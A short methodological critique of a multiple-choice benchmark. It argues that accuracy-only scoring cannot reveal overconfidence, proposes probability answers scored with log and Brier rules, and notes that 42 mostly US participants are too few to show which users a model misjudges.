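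The benchmark can't show overconfidence in its current form, because it scores only accuracy and gives no credit for declining to answer. A blind guess among four options scores 25% on average, so a model always does better by guessing than by declining. A tester could fix this by asking for a probability for each option and scoring the answers with the log and Brier rules, preferably with the synthetic events removed. That would give 4,200 forecasts, enough for a fair estimate of the overall gap between confidence and accuracy. But the forecasts would cover only 42 people, about three-quarters of them in the United States, and that is too few people to show which kinds of users a model misjudges.
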